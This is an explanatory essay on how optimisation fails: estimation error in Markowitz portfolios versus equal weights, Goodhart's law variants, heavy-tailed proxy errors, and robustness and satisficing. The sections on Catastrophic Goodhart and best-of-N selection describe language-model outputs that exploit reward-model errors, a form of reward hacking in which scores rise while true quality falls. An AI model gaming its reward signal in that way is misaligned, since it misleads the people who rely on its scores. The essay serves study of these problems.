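Investors face a harder version of the depot problem, since they can mix assets in any proportions. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the mixture with the best balance of average return and risk. The method needs each asset's average return and volatility, and the correlation between every pair, which for 25 assets means 350 numbers. Investors estimate these from past returns, so the mixture that looks best will partly reflect accidents in the data. This is why *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimiser's curse to overfitting in machine learning.

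In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 such models on seven datasets of monthly returns. They used past returns to choose each model's mixture of assets and later returns to judge it. Their baseline was an equal share of the money in every asset, which requires no estimates. They compared turnover (the amount of trading), the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation) and the certainty-equivalent return (the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in exchange for the risky one). None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares.

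*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the paper, gives an example of how a small error can ruin an optimised portfolio. Two assets each have an average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best mixture is half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return as 9%, Markowitz's method puts 635% of the investor's money into it, funded by selling borrowed shares of the other asset worth 535% of that money.

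On the investor's figures, this portfolio should return 14.4%. It actually returns 8% on average, the same as an equal split, but with a volatility of 26% instead of 20%. Without the option of selling short, the investor would have put everything into the first asset, which would have done almost no harm. DeMiguel and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Models designed to allow for estimation error but that permitted short selling did much worse than those that excluded it. The model with the best Sharpe ratios excluded short selling and only minimised risk, so it didn't need estimates of average returns, which cause most of the harm.

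They also calculated how much data Markowitz's basic method would need to beat equal shares. With figures typical of the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors usually use five or ten years of data.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) replied in *In Defense of Optimization* that the fault lies in estimating average returns from short recent samples, which often give implausible figures. They built more than 50,000 optimised portfolios from 13 datasets, using longer samples or simple but plausible assumptions, and these usually beat portfolios divided equally among the assets. Kritzman and colleagues restated their case in 2025 on the website of State Street, which sells investment services. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, derive rules for choosing between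 passive and optimised portfolios when investors can forecast returns. These replies seem compatible with the original finding, since both sides blame the estimates rather than the mathematics.

*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test with data up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's basic method, which used ten years of data to choose each portfolio.

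| Dataset | Assets | Best mixture with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 11 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 11 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Country indexes | 9 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Market, size and value factors | 3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shares grouped by size and value | 21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The same with additional factors | 24 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

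Optimising did significantly worse than equal shares for the industries and significantly better in the last dataset. The other differences could be due to chance. The success in the last dataset is surprising because it has so many assets, but it also has the widest gap between equal shares and the best mixture, so a strategy can miss the best mixture by more and still beat equal shares. Across all the strategies they tested, Gelmini and Uberti found more cases of a strategy beating equal shares than the original study did, but no strategy did so in every dataset. One sophisticated strategy had the highest ratio of all for the industries, at 0.34, but a slightly negative ratio in the last dataset.

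The optimiser's curse also affects investors who pick a strategy by its track record. In an undated working paper, Bowei Li warns that tests on only a few datasets can suffer from selection bias. To avoid this, Li compares equal shares with 13 rules that researchers had claimed were better, and summarises how each performs across many datasets.

With ten years of data, portfolio optimisation can't reliably distinguish a good mixture of assets from a lucky one, so we can't assume that it keeps a mixture because it is better. Equal shares also start with an advantage, because spreading money across many assets already removes much of the risk.

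### Optimising a proxy

More data won't help if a measure tracks the wrong thing. A proxy is a measure that someone optimises in place of what they want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

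In the regressional type, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also favours noise. This is called the optimiser's curse, though selecting by the proxy usually still helps. In the extremal type, the proxy works for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones. For example, shorter delivery rounds usually take less time, but the very shortest may go through a crowded town centre and take longer. A firm that learned from ordinary rounds to prefer short ones would then choose a slower round.

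In the causal type, the process acts on differences that are wrongly assumed to affect the result. Suppose a firm notices that drivers with clean vans are more punctual, and orders everyone to wash their vans. If being careful caused both, the washing won't improve punctuality. In the adversarial type, other people respond to the proxy for their own reasons. If a firm pays drivers for each parcel they mark as delivered, some will mark parcels that are still in the van. The measure was accurate when the firm adopted it, but the payments made it less accurate.

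A flawed proxy's usefulness can depend on how hard one optimises it. Suppose candidates' true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and someone keeps the candidate with the highest score. One scoring method adds a bell-curve error, also with a standard deviation of 1, to each true value. Another is perfectly accurate, except that one candidate in a thousand gets an enormous score unrelated to its true value.

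| Candidates | True value of the winner with bell-curve errors | True value of the winner with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The method with rare but huge errors works better than the other when searching a hundred candidates, but it is useless when searching ten thousand. A search that large will almost certainly hit at least one huge error, and the candidate it selects will be no better on average than one picked at random. Someone who tested both methods only on small searches would therefore choose the wrong one for a large search.

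*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when a system is optimised for a score that measures true value with some error. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, harder optimisation keeps improving the true value. If they are heavy-tailed, a system can reach arbitrarily high scores while doing no better than before, because a huge score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from real merit.

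Developers of language models often try to prevent this by limiting the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. But Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the scoring errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an error of at least t points has a probability of 1/t², so an error of at least a trillion points occurs once in 10²⁴ outputs. A model trained to produce these outputs once in 10,000 times will average at least 100 million points, but its divergence from the original will be less than a hundredth of a bit. Its other outputs can stay the same, so its true performance hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues tested some existing scoring models and found results consistent with light tails, so they showed that this failure could happen but did not observe it.

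### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers often improve a language model's answers by generating N of them and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, so its score is a proxy for their actual preferences.

The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected harder by the smaller models' scores, the true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, their results fitted the formula:

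gain in true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest when d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so the gain declines slowly as N increases. If the gain peaked at 100 answers, it would take about five million to lose all of it, assuming the formula held that far. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true score fell.

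Work from 2025 treats the rise and fall as a general property of the method. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do well with the right N but may get worse when N is too large. They propose a more cautious method that doesn't simply take the highest-scoring answer, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as the number of answers grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Hadi Khalaf and colleagues show that eventual decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-N, and give a way to find the best stopping point. Finding that point requires some information about true quality, which the reward model was supposed to make unnecessary.

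True scores can fall even when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, because the reassuring result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of true value. If padding an answer raises its score while making it less useful, selecting for high scores can reduce quality even without very large errors.

### Robust to some things and fragile to others

A system optimised for the right objective, using accurate information, can also fail when its surroundings change. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Jean Carlson and John Doyle study a model forest in which sparks fall more often in some places than others. A designer chooses where to leave gaps between the trees, and a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The best layouts put most of their gaps where sparks are common. They lose few trees to sparks there but can lose a great many to a spark that falls where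 sparks are rare.

Suppose a forest has ten plots in a row, and the manager can afford three firebreaks. One spark falls each year and burns everything between the nearest breaks. It has a 30% chance of landing in each of the first three plots and a 10% chance of landing somewhere in the other seven. The best plan puts a break after each of the first three plots and leaves the other seven as a single block, for an average loss of 1.6 plots a year. Spacing the breaks almost evenly, in blocks of two, three, two and three plots, gives an average loss of about 2.4.

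If the climate changes and sparks become equally likely everywhere, the optimised forest loses 5.2 plots a year and the evenly divided one loses 2.6. The manager was right about the old climate, but the case for the optimised layout depended on conditions staying the same. Even so, the optimised layout is the better choice unless the manager thinks such a change has more than about a 23% chance, because the evenly divided forest loses more plots on average while the old climate lasts.

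Carlson and Doyle think that many engineered and biological systems are robust yet fragile in this way. Not every optimised system is, since a firebreak in the right place might protect against both kinds of spark. But limited resources used against a rare danger are unavailable for a common one, and optimising for past conditions tends to remove protection that was never used.

### Counting the cost of optimising

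Searching takes time and money, which the objective often leaves out. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually can't find the best option and instead look for one that is good enough. He called this satisficing.

Suppose a firm wants a second-hand van. Each van is worth between zero and £10,000 more to the firm than its price, with every value in that range equally likely, and each inspection costs £200. If the firm inspects 50 vans and buys the best, it gains £9,804 on average but spends £10,000 on inspections, so it would have been better off buying the first van it saw. If it decides in advance how many to inspect, the best number is six, which leaves an average gain of £7,371 after inspection costs.

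A firm that takes the first van worth at least £8,000 does better. On average it inspects five vans and gets one worth £9,000, which leaves £8,000 after inspection costs. The threshold is right because a firm offered an £8,000 van has a one in five chance of finding a better one at the next inspection, and the better van would be worth £1,000 more on average. The expected gain from another inspection is therefore £200, the same as its cost.

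In this example, satisficing is optimal once the objective includes the cost of searching. But to calculate the threshold, the firm had to know how the vans' values were distributed. Simon thought people often lack this knowledge, and instead raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are hard to find. This may not give the best threshold, but working out a better one would also take time.

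Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian deal with this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. For instance, a delivery round with 15 stops can be driven in about 1.3 trillion different orders. A program that checks a million orders a second would take 15 days to find the shortest, long after the parcels are due. A program that spends a minute swapping stops to shorten the route and then sends the van out is far better, though its routes are usually longer than the shortest.

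A bounded-optimal program is defined as one that does at least as well as its rivals once computing time is counted. However, somebody has to find that program, which may be much harder than finding a good round. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when given a machine faster by a factor that stays the same however hard the problems become. A program that always needs a machine three times faster can meet this standard, but not one that needs the speed to double with each extra stop.
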